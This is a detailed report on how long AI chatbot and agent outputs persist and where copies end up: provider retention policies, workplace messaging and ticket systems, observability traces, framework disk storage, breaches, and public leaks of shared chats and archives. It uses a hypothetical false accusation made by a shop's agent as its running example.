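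The findings on retention are less clear. King and colleagues write in one passage that every developer appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks, but their comparison table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. The table seems more accurate for ordinary chats, since the study gives fixed retention periods for Google and Anthropic. The broader statement is still reasonable for exceptions to those periods, because a company that may keep chats "as necessary" to enforce its rules has set no deadline for deleting them.

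Only Microsoft's policies described removing identifying details from users' chats before training. King and colleagues acknowledge that other providers may do this without disclosing it. Their study covers consumer chatbots, so it offers little guidance on what happens to text from an agent that a business runs through an API.

### Promises and what happens in practice

Providers often change their retention terms, sometimes shortening how long they keep data and sometimes lengthening it. A 2024 version of Anthropic's terms allowed retention for 90 days, or ten years for feedback; its API terms now allow 30 days and five years. Anthropic then lengthened retention for consumers who allow training on their data. Google Cloud kept flagged prompts for up to 30 days in 2025 and now keeps them for up to 90. Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training when King and colleagues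 examined its terms, but by May 2026 it was including them, with steps to remove identifying details. Finding out how long a provider may have kept a reply therefore requires the terms that applied at the time.

The exceptions are harder to assess than the retention periods, because providers' terms give no figures for how many conversations the exceptions cover. Every provider reserves the right to keep text longer where the law requires it, and court orders have overridden the ordinary schedules. Most also make exceptions for safety or security. These exceptions are sensible, since deleting evidence of an attack on schedule could harm customers. But how much Anthropic's two-year period for flagged chats matters to most people depends on whether its systems flag one chat in a million or one in twenty.

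There is some reason to believe the promises. King and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can require businesses to follow their published privacy policies. A company that kept everything while promising deletion would also need many engineers to stay quiet. Honest mistakes are more plausible than deliberate deception, such as a deletion job that fails without anyone noticing, or a forgotten copy on a system the deletion schedule doesn't cover.

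A developer complained on a forum that OpenAI's API logs had outlasted 30 days, but OpenAI's published terms are not enough to determine why. OpenAI may have kept the text by mistake, contrary to those terms. Other explanations are consistent with the terms. "Logs" could have meant stored responses, which OpenAI keeps for at least 30 days, or saved conversations, which it keeps until the operator deletes them. A legal or safety exception might also have applied. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing which feature had saved the text and what OpenAI's storage still contained after the deadline.

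## What messaging, email and support-ticket systems keep

A provider's terms cover only its own copy. Once an agent's text reaches a mailbox, a chat channel or a support ticket, the organisation that runs the account usually decides how long to keep it. Many organisations never set a limit, so these copies can outlast a 30-day provider log by years.

### How Microsoft 365 Copilot deletes a reply

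Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's workplace software, including Word, Outlook and the chat service Teams. Suppose an employee at the furniture shop pastes Priya Nair's complaint into Copilot and asks for a summary, and the summary repeats the claim that Tom Hale stole from customers. Microsoft says it stores the prompt and the response in a hidden folder in that employee's mailbox. Compliance staff can search the text with eDiscovery tools, which find records for lawsuits and investigations, but Microsoft did not design the folder for employees or administrators to open directly.

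Closing the chat window hides the exchange but leaves it in the folder. An organisation that wants the text to expire has to set a retention policy, which is a rule for keeping records, deleting them, or both. Deletion then goes through four steps:

1. The retention period ends.
2. A timer job, meaning a program that runs at intervals, finds the expired text and transfers it to a second hidden folder called SubstrateHolds. This usually takes one to seven days.
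3. The text stays in SubstrateHolds for at least a day. This is soft deletion, since compliance staff can still find the text.
4. The timer job runs again, usually within another one to seven days, and deletes the text permanently.

A policy set to delete text after one day can therefore take 16 days to delete it: one for the retention period, seven for the first run of the timer job, one in the second folder and seven for the last run. A legal hold on the mailbox, or a second policy that requires the organisation to keep the same text, stops the fourth step for as long as it applies.

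The employee may be able to delete the chat herself, but the effect depends on the policy. If the policy only deletes, her action starts the deletion process early. If the policy keeps everything for 30 days first, the chat disappears from her screen, but compliance staff can still find it until the 30 days are over. Microsoft warns that the messages people can see in an app don't reliably show what the organisation still holds. If her account is closed when she leaves the company, Microsoft moves the text covered by a policy to an inactive mailbox instead of removing it.

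Copilot also writes to places outside the hidden folder. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, lists them for investigators. Copilot saves facts about a user's work, called memories, among the contacts in the user's mailbox. Retention policies and legal holds do not apply to memories, and deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it. A memory that Hale was a thief would therefore remain after the chat was deleted. If Hale sued, a hold would preserve the chat, but the employee could still delete the memory, which might be better evidence of why Copilot kept repeating the claim.

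Facilitator, an agent that takes notes in Teams meetings, leaves text in more places. Its chat messages go into a hidden folder in every attendee's mailbox, its notes go into the file storage of the person who started the agent, and any task it assigns goes to the assignee's mailbox. If six people discussed Nair's complaint in a meeting with Facilitator running, the agent's remarks about Hale could end up in six mailboxes.

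Users can ask Microsoft to erase their Copilot history, but Microsoft says the request covers all the apps at once and doesn't remove text already saved in a file. Administrators can search for particular text and remove it, up to ten items per mailbox at a time. Microsoft tells them to lift any holds and retention policies on the mailbox first and restore them afterwards. This would work well for removing one bad summary from one mailbox. It is riskier during a lawsuit, because lifting the hold leaves the rest of the mailbox unprotected until someone restores the hold.

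An organisation's deletion rule may also have missed some replies. Microsoft (2026) told customers in June 2026 that its retention policies had not consistently covered all Copilot apps, and it extended them automatically.

### The defaults in Slack, Teams, Discord and Zendesk

Copilot's hidden folders are unusually elaborate, but other systems also separate what users see from what the company keeps. The table compares four of them.

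| System | How long text lasts by default | Who can change this | What users can delete | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Life of the workspace on paid plans; 90 days or one year on the free plan | Workspace or organisation owners; members, if owners allow it | Usually their own messages | Deleted messages in exports, under some settings; original files in connected apps |
| Teams | No limit unless the organisation sets a policy | The organisation's administrators | Their own messages | Copies under a hold; copies in other organisations' mailboxes |
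| Discord | Until someone deletes it | Discord sets the other periods | Their own messages, while they still have access to the channel | Public posts, for up to two years; backups, for 30 to 45 days |
| Zendesk | Until staff or a deletion schedule removes it | Administrators and staff with permission | Customers cannot delete tickets; staff with permission can | Emails already sent; messaging data; Slack threads |

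The default matters because many organisations do not change it. Michigan State University's *Spartan 365*, for example, lists its Teams chats as having no retention policy by default. Zendesk acknowledges that some support teams never delete tickets.

Conversations between organisations are harder to clear. In a Slack channel that two companies share, each company's retention settings apply only to messages from its own members, according to Slack's *Edit message retention settings for specific conversations*. If the shop shares a channel with a delivery contractor and the contractor's manager quotes the accusation, the contractor decides how long that message is kept. In Teams, by contrast, when one organisation's policy deletes a message, it disappears from the app for everyone in the conversation, but Microsoft says that copies remain in the mailboxes of participants from other organisations,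 where their administrators can still find them.

If an employee edits a Teams message that a retention policy covers, the original version goes into the SubstrateHolds folder and stays there until the policy allows its deletion. If the employee deletes the message instead, it takes 21 days to reach that folder. Anyone who joins a chat and receives its earlier messages also gets copies of them in their own mailbox, with the original dates.

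Discord, a chat service popular with online communities, gives individual users more control. Users can delete any message they have posted, provided they can still enter the channel. A business that runs an agent on Discord might lose this ability if a community removed the agent after a bad reply, and would then have to ask Discord for help. Closing the agent's account would not help a person named in its messages, because Discord continues to show the messages and only removes their link to the account. Discord also keeps correspondence with its support staff for five years after a request closes, in case of a dispute, so if Hale quoted the accusation when asking for its removal, his request could become one of the longest-lasting copies.

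### How long a bot's ticket lasts

If only a bot has handled a Zendesk ticket, Zendesk marks it as solved four days after the last message, unless the bot ends the conversation sooner. The ticket closes four days later. Zendesk's deletion schedules can only remove tickets that have been closed for more than 120 days, so the earliest automatic deletion comes about 128 days after the last message. Staff with permission can delete a solved ticket by hand well before that, but only if they know it needs deleting.

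The messaging system that holds the original conversation has a separate deletion schedule from the ticket. Zendesk recommends deleting bot-only conversations after 30 days, but an administrator must create and activate the schedule before it deletes anything. A company that followed this recommendation could delete the original conversation within about a month and still have the ticket three months later.

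Staff who want to keep a ticket can redact just the sentence about Hale, which permanently blanks out those words. Zendesk lists several limits on redaction. It doesn't change emails already sent, Slack threads, or messages in the separate services that run the bots. If staff have merged the ticket with another, the merged ticket keeps the text, and nobody can redact the internal note that the merge creates. Staff also have to redact each occurrence of a phrase separately, so an employee who blanks out the agent's accusation could easily miss the apology that quotes it.

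If Zendesk's software has written an AI summary of the ticket, redacting the ticket immediately deletes the summary from Zendesk's systems. Few of the other copies in the shop's software are deleted along with their source.

### Why later staff may believe the ticket

A support ticket keeps several kinds of text together. Nair's contains her name and email address, her account of the missing sofa, the agent's accusation, the employee's apology and perhaps internal notes about whether to offer a refund. Her personal and order details are probably accurate, which may make the agent's statements look more reliable than they are.

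Zendesk promotes bot tickets as part of a "single source of truth" about customers. The ticket does show what the agent told Nair, but its account of why the delivery failed may be wrong. An employee who opens it next spring to learn the cause will find the agent's explanation stated confidently, whether or not it is correct.

The word "solved" could add to the confusion, because it describes the state of the conversation, not whether the agent was right. If Nair had given up and bought a sofa elsewhere, the ticket would have been marked "solved" after four days of silence, with the accusation in it and no apology. Most employees could read that ticket but not edit it.

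Zendesk offers some protection by marking tickets that only a bot has handled with a badge and a robot icon, and it encourages businesses to review these tickets for bad answers. A careful employee could therefore notice that no human had checked the claim about Hale. Zendesk's product pages describe how it expects staff to use tickets but give no figures on how often staff act on a bot's statement without checking it. Busy support teams probably do so at least sometimes, since Zendesk shows employees the customer's history so that they don't have to ask again.

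### The Salesloft Drift theft

Unauthorized people can also get hold of old tickets. In August 2025, attackers stole support records from companies that used Drift, Salesloft's chat tool for business websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records that calls support tickets "cases". The connection relied on OAuth tokens, credentials that let one program read data in another without a person logging in each time.

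The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025, according to findings by the security firm Mandiant reported in The Hacker News (2025). They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for its customers' connections. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

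*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. Between about 8 and 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data, including support cases and user details, from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the text for passwords and keys to cloud services, which Google's team believes was their main aim. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that users had connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

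The internet security company Cloudflare (2025) reported that attackers entered its Salesforce account on 12 August. Two days later they spent several hours working out how its support system was organised, and on 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from the remaining logs. It learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the copying.

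The stolen cases contained subject lines, customers' contact details and the body of the correspondence, but no attachments. Cloudflare searched this text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let software control a customer's Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. The cases may well have held more secrets, because Cloudflare built its search tools to detect its own credentials, and customers could also have pasted in passwords for other companies' services. Cloudflare had no similar remedy for the stolen names, phone numbers and descriptions of customers' problems.

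### What people typed and what software wrote

In Cloudflare's case, at least, the attackers got in through a chatbot's connection to Salesforce. The published accounts don't suggest that they exploited anything the chatbot had said. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the theft to a "third-party AI agent", which could give the impression that an AI had leaked its own conversations.

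Cloudflare attributes the secrets in its support cases to people. It doesn't ask customers for keys, but some paste keys or logs into a case while trying to get a problem fixed. Cloudflare's sales and support teams also use cases to comment to one another. Cloudflare gives no figure for text written by an AI system, and the cases may have contained none.

The theft is still relevant to AI output because the attackers copied the case text in bulk, regardless of who had written it. If an agent had answered some of those customers in the same fields, its replies would have been stolen too. An agent could also repeat a customer's key in its answer, and staff who redacted the customer's message might overlook the second copy.

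### What a breach report can establish

A report like Cloudflare's is strong evidence that text was stored where it could be stolen, because the company searched the stolen data itself and had little reason to invent an embarrassing number. Such reports are much weaker evidence of how often tickets leak, because they exist only when a company detects a theft and chooses or is required to disclose it. They also leave out companies with similar connections that lost nothing.

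By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them, according to The Hacker News, while Cloudflare wrote that hundreds were affected. All of these cases came from one failure at one supplier, so counting them as separate breaches would greatly overstate how often suppliers fail.

Cloudflare also does not give the ages of the stolen cases or of the 104 tokens, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the stolen data a one-year limit on keeping cases would have protected. Such a limit protects only cases older than the limit, and some ticket systems set a minimum for it. Even with the strictest deletion schedule Zendesk allows, a thief who got into an account would find about four months of closed tickets, unless staff had deleted them by hand.

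## Measurements of what agents leave in logs and on disk

The ticket contains what the furniture shop's agent told Priya Nair. The shop's software may also have recorded the steps that led to the reply, either with a monitoring service or on the disk of the machine that ran the agent. Researchers have measured in some detail what agents leave on disk, but most of what is known about monitoring services comes from their documentation.

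### What a trace contains

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reviews 90 studies and describes two ways of collecting an agent's records. Developers can build recording code into the agent's software that runs at every model or tool call, or intercept the outgoing calls at a gateway.

A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation and its timing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define spans for calling a model, running a tool and searching documents. A span for a model call normally records the model's name, any error and the amount of text processed. If the operator opts in, it also records the instructions, the chat history sent to the model and the reply. Other spans can hold a tool's inputs and results, or the documents a search retrieved.

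Nair's question would produce at least three spans. The first covers the model's request for the order record, the second covers the lookup that returns the note about Tom Hale's route, and the third covers the model's processing of that note and its false reply. If Nair answers, the conversation is sent to the model again, which adds a second copy of the accusation to the log.

The recording code sends this material over the network while the agent works. According to Grafana's *Data handling and privacy*, its agent-monitoring product receives messages and tool results directly from the operator's software. It receives traces and measurements through a collector, a program that gathers and forwards monitoring data.

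A trace can hold sensitive text that does not appear in the reply. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios each, looking for secrets in the inputs sent to tools and in logs of the agents' reasoning. In over 65% of scenarios, secrets reached one of these places while the reply to the user contained none. The scenarios were artificial, so the percentage may not apply to a furniture shop. But in Hale's case, the reply to Nair could easily have been polite, with the guess about theft only in the trace.

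### Default settings and retention periods

OpenTelemetry advises that monitoring tools not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because these are often large and sensitive. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace. It gives access control as the reason, but deletion should also be simpler when the traces don't contain the text.

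Several tools record agents' prompts and responses. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, a third-party package, does so unless the operator turns this off. OpenAI's own agent toolkit has the same default, according to code on GitHub. Grafana captures unaltered messages from most agents, but only metadata, such as timings and tool names, from coding agents. Before version 3.0, Sentry's software recorded prompts and responses only if the developer opted in, so a routine upgrade could start collecting them.

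Grafana keeps conversations for 30 days by default. Customers can ask for as little as 14 days or, by exception, as much as a year. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* gives a default of 15 days for traces from live agents, rising to 90 on some plans. Langfuse deletes nothing automatically unless the operator sets a retention policy, and its two cheapest cloud plans do not offer one. Customers on its Hobby plan can view only the last 30 days of traces, but the older ones still exist.

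These periods don't apply to the test datasets that engineers build from the traces. Datadog keeps datasets for three years. Langfuse keeps a dataset entry after deleting the trace it came from. LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring service, keeps datasets indefinitely. By default, deleting an entry clears only the current version of the dataset, and LangChain tells customers to request a "hard delete" to remove the text from every version.

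LangSmith can also extend a trace's retention automatically. When an operator creates a rule that selects certain traces, or a program that scores them, LangSmith by default moves each matching trace to a longer retention period. For cloud customers, the maximum has been 180 days since September 2026. If one step matches, LangSmith keeps the whole trace longer. LangChain reasons that such traces are more interesting, which is probably true, but a rule that selected customer complaints would keep the accusation against Hale longer than the records of uneventful deliveries.

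### One personal assistant's disk

Some agents keep most of their records on the user's machine. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They copied the disk before and after each action and compared the copies to find which files had changed.

OpenClaw's transcripts held the full conversation, the tool calls with their results, and whatever reasoning the model's provider had returned. The user may not have seen all of this. OpenClaw deleted its running logs after 24 hours, but not its transcripts. Deleting a conversation only renamed the transcript file and removed it from an index. When the agent delegated work to a temporary helper agent, the helper's transcript often stayed on disk after cleanup. The study covers a single version of OpenClaw on Linux, and other agents may store less.

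### How *The Hidden Footprint* counted the data

In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) compared eight agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. They set up each framework to save its sessions as its documentation describes, and gave all eight the same model, tools and tasks. They report 1,061 runs, of which 509 belong to the main study and 552 are replications and variants.

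Nearly every run started in a fresh sandbox, an isolated area with its own working folder and home folder. Software often stores hidden databases and settings in the home folder. The team listed every file before and after each run and attributed any new data to the agent, excluding shared downloads and files that a framework had copied in during setup. As a check, they repeated three tasks in stricter isolation, which changed the totals by at most 8.5%.

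In the main task, an agent answered five questions about ten documents totalling 600 KB and was told to reread some files. The table gives averages over 30 runs per framework, except the last column, which comes from ten runs.

| Framework | Correct answers | Data left per task | Duplication factor | After storing each piece once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 5.10 MB | 12.8 | 0.50 MB |
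| AutoGen | 86% | 2.49 MB | 8.4 | 0.07 MB |
| InfiAgent | 100% | 2.12 MB | 1.8 | 0.36 MB |
| Agno | 99.3% | 1.15 MB | 2.5 | 0.06 MB |
| LlamaIndex | 100% | 0.93 MB | 4.2 | 0.09 MB |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 100% | 0.33 MB | 1.6 | 0.07 MB |
| CrewAI | 100% | 0.32 MB | 1.5 | 0.05 MB |
| SmolAgents | 100% | None | – | – |

Among the five frameworks that saved data and answered every question correctly, LangGraph left 15.7 times as much data as CrewAI. The agents didn't need the saved data to answer. When the team turned saving off in five frameworks, accuracy stayed about the same and nothing remained on the disk.

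Saved data also let LangGraph continue a conversation after a restart, which CrewAI could not do. When Yu and colleagues limited six frameworks to the conversation history, the spread fell to 3.9-fold, so much of the original difference came from extra records that the default settings keep.

Differences in the agents' behaviour do not explain the whole spread either. The team replayed one scripted run, with identical text, through the seven frameworks that save data. The amount stored still ranged from 188 KB to 1,254 KB.

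### A 200-round loop and a deployed system

In another test, an agent read a 2 KB status file 200 times, as a monitoring agent might, for a total of about 400 KB of text. LangGraph left an average of 323 MB, roughly 800 times as much, and AutoGen left 102 MB.

LangGraph and LlamaIndex both saved the full message history at every step. If a framework saves once per round, the first save contains one copy of the file and the last contains 200. Together the saves hold 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 copies, or about 40 MB. LangGraph's much larger total probably reflects several saves per round and the other text in the history. In this simple model, doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the data. LangGraph's measured growth was less regular, with 10 MB after 25 rounds, 30 MB after 50, 153 MB after 100 and 323 MB after 200. Yu and colleagues warn against treating these four points as a law.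 LlamaIndex's default setup left about 56 MB after 200 rounds, but its newest save was only 645 KB.

The team also measured a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes. One task delivered 2.6 MB of finished work and left 131 MB on disk, including 79 MB of the framework's own records and 49 MB of input and reference files. This task was unusually large; the median across the eight tasks they examined was 715 KB.

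The eight tasks left 442 MB in total. The stores meant for conversations held 1% of it, and traces, service logs and debugging records held 66%. In the laboratory runs, this framework's raw traces were complete enough to rebuild the conversation, so an operator who deleted only the conversation stores would probably leave most of the text behind. This is an inference, because the team collected only file sizes and categories from the live system.

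The system ran on InfiAgent, which Yu also helped to create. The study's results were unfavorable to InfiAgent, which stored more than any other framework in the scripted test. Still, a single deployment of one framework cannot show what is typical. The laboratory figures cannot either, because they come from particular software versions with default settings, working on synthetic tasks. Some of those tasks were designed to make agents reread text, but LangGraph repeated the source text even more often when agents could explore the documents freely.

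The measurements also cover only local storage. The team switched off the OpenAI toolkit's remote tracing, so the toolkit's 0.33 MB excludes the copy it would normally send to OpenAI. SmolAgents' figure of zero likewise excludes the model provider's log.

### Why ordinary file inspection misses copies

The duplication factor is the total amount of stored content divided by the amount left after removing duplicates. LangGraph's factor of 12.8 means that about 92% of its stored content was duplicate.

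A common way to find duplicates is to cut files into chunks and look for identical ones. On one LangGraph store, this found almost no duplication, a factor of 1.01. But a compression program shrank the same store 142-fold, so it was almost certainly full of repeats.

Yu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how the software writes text to disk. SQLite, a database that many frameworks use, splits long text across 4 KB pages and puts its own bookkeeping data in between, so two copies of a document can break in different places. JSON, a common format for structured text, replaces some characters with codes, so an embedded copy no longer matches the original file. The team therefore read each database cell and each log line separately, which gave a factor of 12.1 for the same store. On test stores they built with every piece appearing five times, their method gave 5.0, and the ordinary one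 gave between 1.6 and 2.4.

The same problem could affect an employee who searches the disk for text to delete. Hale's name is short and plain, so a search would probably find most copies. A search for the whole apology could miss copies split by a page break, and a search for "José" could miss copies that store the accented letter as a code.

### What duplication does to deletion

Suppose the shop's framework saves the whole conversation after every message, and the false reply is the fourth of ten messages. Seven saves contain it, from the fourth to the tenth, so deleting only the first of these leaves six. If Nair writes again, the agent will normally continue from the newest save, which still contains the accusation. In general, message k of an n-message conversation appears in n − k + 1 saves, so the earlier a mistake occurs, the more saves contain it.

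Long-running conversations make this worse. Ten identical tasks left 95.2 MB when Yu and colleagues ran them in one continuing LangGraph conversation, compared with 5.8 MB when they ran them in ten separate ones. If the shop kept a single conversation per customer, Nair's order for a lamp next year could produce new copies of the accusation.

Twelve copies in one database do not cause twelve times the harm of one, because the same few people can read all of them, and a thief who steals the database learns what the agent said about Hale only once. In the earlier model, duplication hardly changes how often someone comes across the text, but it can greatly extend how long the text lasts, because the text remains until every copy is deleted. A copy's size is also a poor guide to its harm, since the agent's memory note about Hale is one of the more harmful copies but takes up fewer than 60 bytes.

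The shop could delete the whole conversation, but that would also destroy Hale's evidence. If it has no legal duty to keep the older saves, it could instead keep only the newest one. Yu and colleagues tried this with LangGraph on ten tasks. The data left per task fell from 5.10 MB to 0.31 MB, the agent still answered every question correctly, and the conversation history could still be recovered. The shop's staff would then have one save to correct instead of several, though the shop might no longer be able to return the agent to an earlier step.

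### Storing each piece once

Yu and colleagues also tested a content-addressed store, which keeps one copy of each distinct piece of text. A program calculates a short code, called a hash, from each piece and puts the hash wherever the text used to appear. Identical pieces have the same hash, so they share one stored copy.

They ran this program on the saved data from 70 completed agent runs. It reduced the volume by factors ranging from 4.8 for the OpenAI toolkit to 32.7 for AutoGen. All 310 files passed the team's restoration checks, and the restored data was as good as the original for reconstructing the history. Ordinary compression made most of the stores smaller still, but reading any of the data would require unpacking the whole archive.

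Yu and colleagues did not test whether storing a piece of text only once makes it easier to delete. Removing the stored piece would remove the text everywhere, but it would also damage any other customer's record that shares the piece. They warn that deleting the references is not enough, because the program must also remove the stored piece once nothing uses it.

The inference is also weaker for short statements like the one about Hale. The program moved only pieces longer than 1 KB, so a one-sentence reply saved on its own would stay in every copy. If the framework saved the conversation as one long piece, each save would differ slightly, and the program would store each one separately. The program also leaves a preview of the text beside each hash, and the preview could include the accusation. Deletion seems more likely to get easier for long passages that repeat exactly, such as a delivery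 schedule that the agent fetched at every turn.

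## Observed exposure: shared links, open databases and web archives

Only staff should be able to read the furniture shop's tickets and traces. But outsiders have repeatedly found other people's AI conversations where anyone could read them, usually because a user had shared a chat or a company had left a database unprotected. Nearly all of these cases involve consumer chatbots rather than agents that businesses run. They still matter for agents because a shared chat or leaked log can contain the model's replies as well as the user's messages.

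### Shared chats in search results

When someone presses a chatbot's share button, the software copies the conversation to a page with its own web address. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, describes the page as a snapshot that is meant for one person or a small group and gives no access to the rest of the user's account. The address contains a long code that is practically impossible to guess, but a search engine can still find the page if the chatbot company leaves it open to search engines or someone posts the link publicly. Strangers can then find the chat by searching for words in it.

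In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users make their shared chats searchable. Users had to choose a chat and tick a box, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*, although OpenAI had apparently once told them on its website that shared links were not designed to appear in search results. An early count found about 4,500 such chats on Google. *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) later reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000, including alleged non-disclosure agreements and questions about relationships. OpenAI did not dispute the larger figure. By then it had withdrawn the option, which it called a "short-lived experiment", according to *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025). It also told users that it was working to remove the chats from search engines, according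 to Search Engine Land.

Forbes (2025) found that pressing "share" in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published the chat on Grok's website and opened it to search engines, with no warning or box to tick. Google estimated that it had indexed more than 370,000 of these chats. PC Gamer noted that users had been complaining about this since at least January, seven months earlier.

Some of the most harmful text in the Grok chats came from the model. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) describes one reply that explained how to make an illegal drug and another that gave detailed instructions for assassinating Musk. Other chatbot replies were harmless until they became public. In Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), a user asks ChatGPT for a story mocking the Egyptian president and gets a detailed critique of political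 repression. Once the chat was public, details in it could have led the authorities to the user.

A shared chat can stay online after it disappears from search results. In July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up many shared Claude chats, some of which reportedly contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Anthropic told Nolan that it doesn't give search engines lists of shared chats, and that people who share a chat are making it public. The search phrase soon stopped working, but many of the links still opened for anyone who had them.

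### Databases that anyone could open

Unlike a shared link, an open database can expose text without the user doing anything. In January 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz took minutes to find a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone could query without a password. Wiz listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, checked them for unusual network connections and ran a simple command that displayed the database's tables.

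One table held over a million log entries, including chat history in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. It had a column for span names, so it was probably an observability log of the kind the shop's software produces. It is less clear how much of the text the model wrote. Wiz refers to "chat history", which would normally include the model's replies, but a Reuters report in ThePrint mentions only users' prompts.

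The earliest entries dated from 6 January, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, so the log covered about three weeks. Outsiders may have been able to read it for a shorter or longer time, since DeepSeek might have opened the database by mistake the day before Wiz looked, or left it open for months while deleting older entries. DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour of Wiz's messages, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*.

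Wiz's co-founder told Reuters that the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too. That is plausible but unproven, and WIRED's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data* (2025) left open whether anyone else had downloaded the data. A standard 30-day retention period would not have reduced the exposure, because every entry was less than 30 days old.

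The best-documented chatbot leak of 2026, from the phone app Chat & Ask AI, involved much longer chat histories. The app passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It belongs to the Turkish company Codeway, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Codeway stored the chats on Firebase, a Google service for app developers, with settings that let almost anyone register as an authorised user and read the app's storage.

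In 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, an independent researcher called Harry said the database gave access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Harry copied a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. The files contained each user's complete chat history, the time of each chat, the model used and the name the user had given the chatbot. Some users had asked for help with suicide or with making methamphetamine. The model providers' retention limits did not apply to these files, just as they did not apply to the furniture shop's own records.

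The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, gives different figures for this leak: 406 million records and 18 million users, from the security group CovertLabs. A record may not be the same as a message, and the counts may come from different dates. Harry copied some of the data, but this is not evidence that anyone with worse intentions did. It is unclear how long the database was open.

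A smaller exposure in October 2026 came closer to the shop's situation. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found an open store of 17.6 million files at 302.ai, an AI service. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, as well as support logs about sex dolls. The researchers did not confirm any malicious access.

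### Chance finds and a systematic audit

Like breach reports, these discoveries don't show how common exposure is, and security researchers also tend to look at companies in the news. CovertLabs reported leaks in 196 of 198 apps, but that proportion would be a useful estimate for app stores in general only if CovertLabs had chosen the apps without regard to whether they leaked.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested the web versions of 42 chat platforms, including specialist ones for health, law and education. Like most commercial websites, these platforms can include scripts from other companies for advertising or for measuring how people use the site. The team modified a browser to record what each script collected and which user action triggered the collection.

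Of the 42 platforms, 21 sent conversation titles to other companies' trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent users' email addresses, which lets the recipient connect a conversation to a person. Chatbots often write the titles automatically. If Nair asked about the shop's reply, a chatbot might title the chat "Delivery driver fired for theft", which would give a tracking company the accusation without Nair's doubts about it.

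This is much better evidence of how common a problem is than a list of leaks, at least for the platforms the team chose. But the text goes to a company's chosen partners rather than to the public, and the partners' software may process the titles without anyone reading them.

### Web archives and their removal procedures

The nonprofit Internet Archive runs the Wayback Machine, which saves dated copies of web pages so that people can see them after they change or disappear. Each copy's address combines the time of capture with the page's original address. A public index lists every saved page whose original address begins with a given string, so it is easy to request a list of every ChatGPT share page in the archive.

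Digital Digging, an investigative newsletter, used the Wayback Machine to check OpenAI's clean-up in August 2025. OpenAI had removed nearly 50,000 shared chats from Google's index, but 110,000 were still in the archive. Soon afterwards, Obsidian Security's *143,000 Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT Chats Publicly Accessible. Were You Exposed?* (2025) described another researcher's search, which also covered Grok, Mistral and Qwen.

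These totals depend on the counting method. Hakan's *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine* describes a journalist's attempt to list the ChatGPT chats. The first version of the program found 20,903, and a version with a corrected pattern for recognising addresses found 101,464. Even the second figure may count some chats more than once, because the archive can save the same page on several dates.

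Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Digital Digging that it would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude all share pages, but that OpenAI had not made one. One email from OpenAI might therefore have achieved more than separate requests from 100,000 users, many of whom did not know their chats were archived.

Common Crawl, another nonprofit, copies web pages in bulk and gives the collection away. Researchers use it, as do AI companies that need training text. Its April 2026 crawl contained 2.19 billion pages, of which 660.5 million had new addresses, according to Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The other 70% or so had addresses it had visited before. If Nair's caption about Tom Hale stayed online for a year, several crawls could each contain a copy.

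A website's owner can use robots.txt, a file of instructions for visiting software, to keep Common Crawl from collecting the site's pages in future crawls. Removing pages already collected is harder. In November 2025, The Atlantic accused Common Crawl of apparently lying to publishers about its activities. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied this on behalf of Common Crawl, but confirmed that the organisation does not edit archive files after publishing them because doing so would break their integrity. When it accepts a removal request, it leaves the page out of later crawls and hides it in its public search tools.

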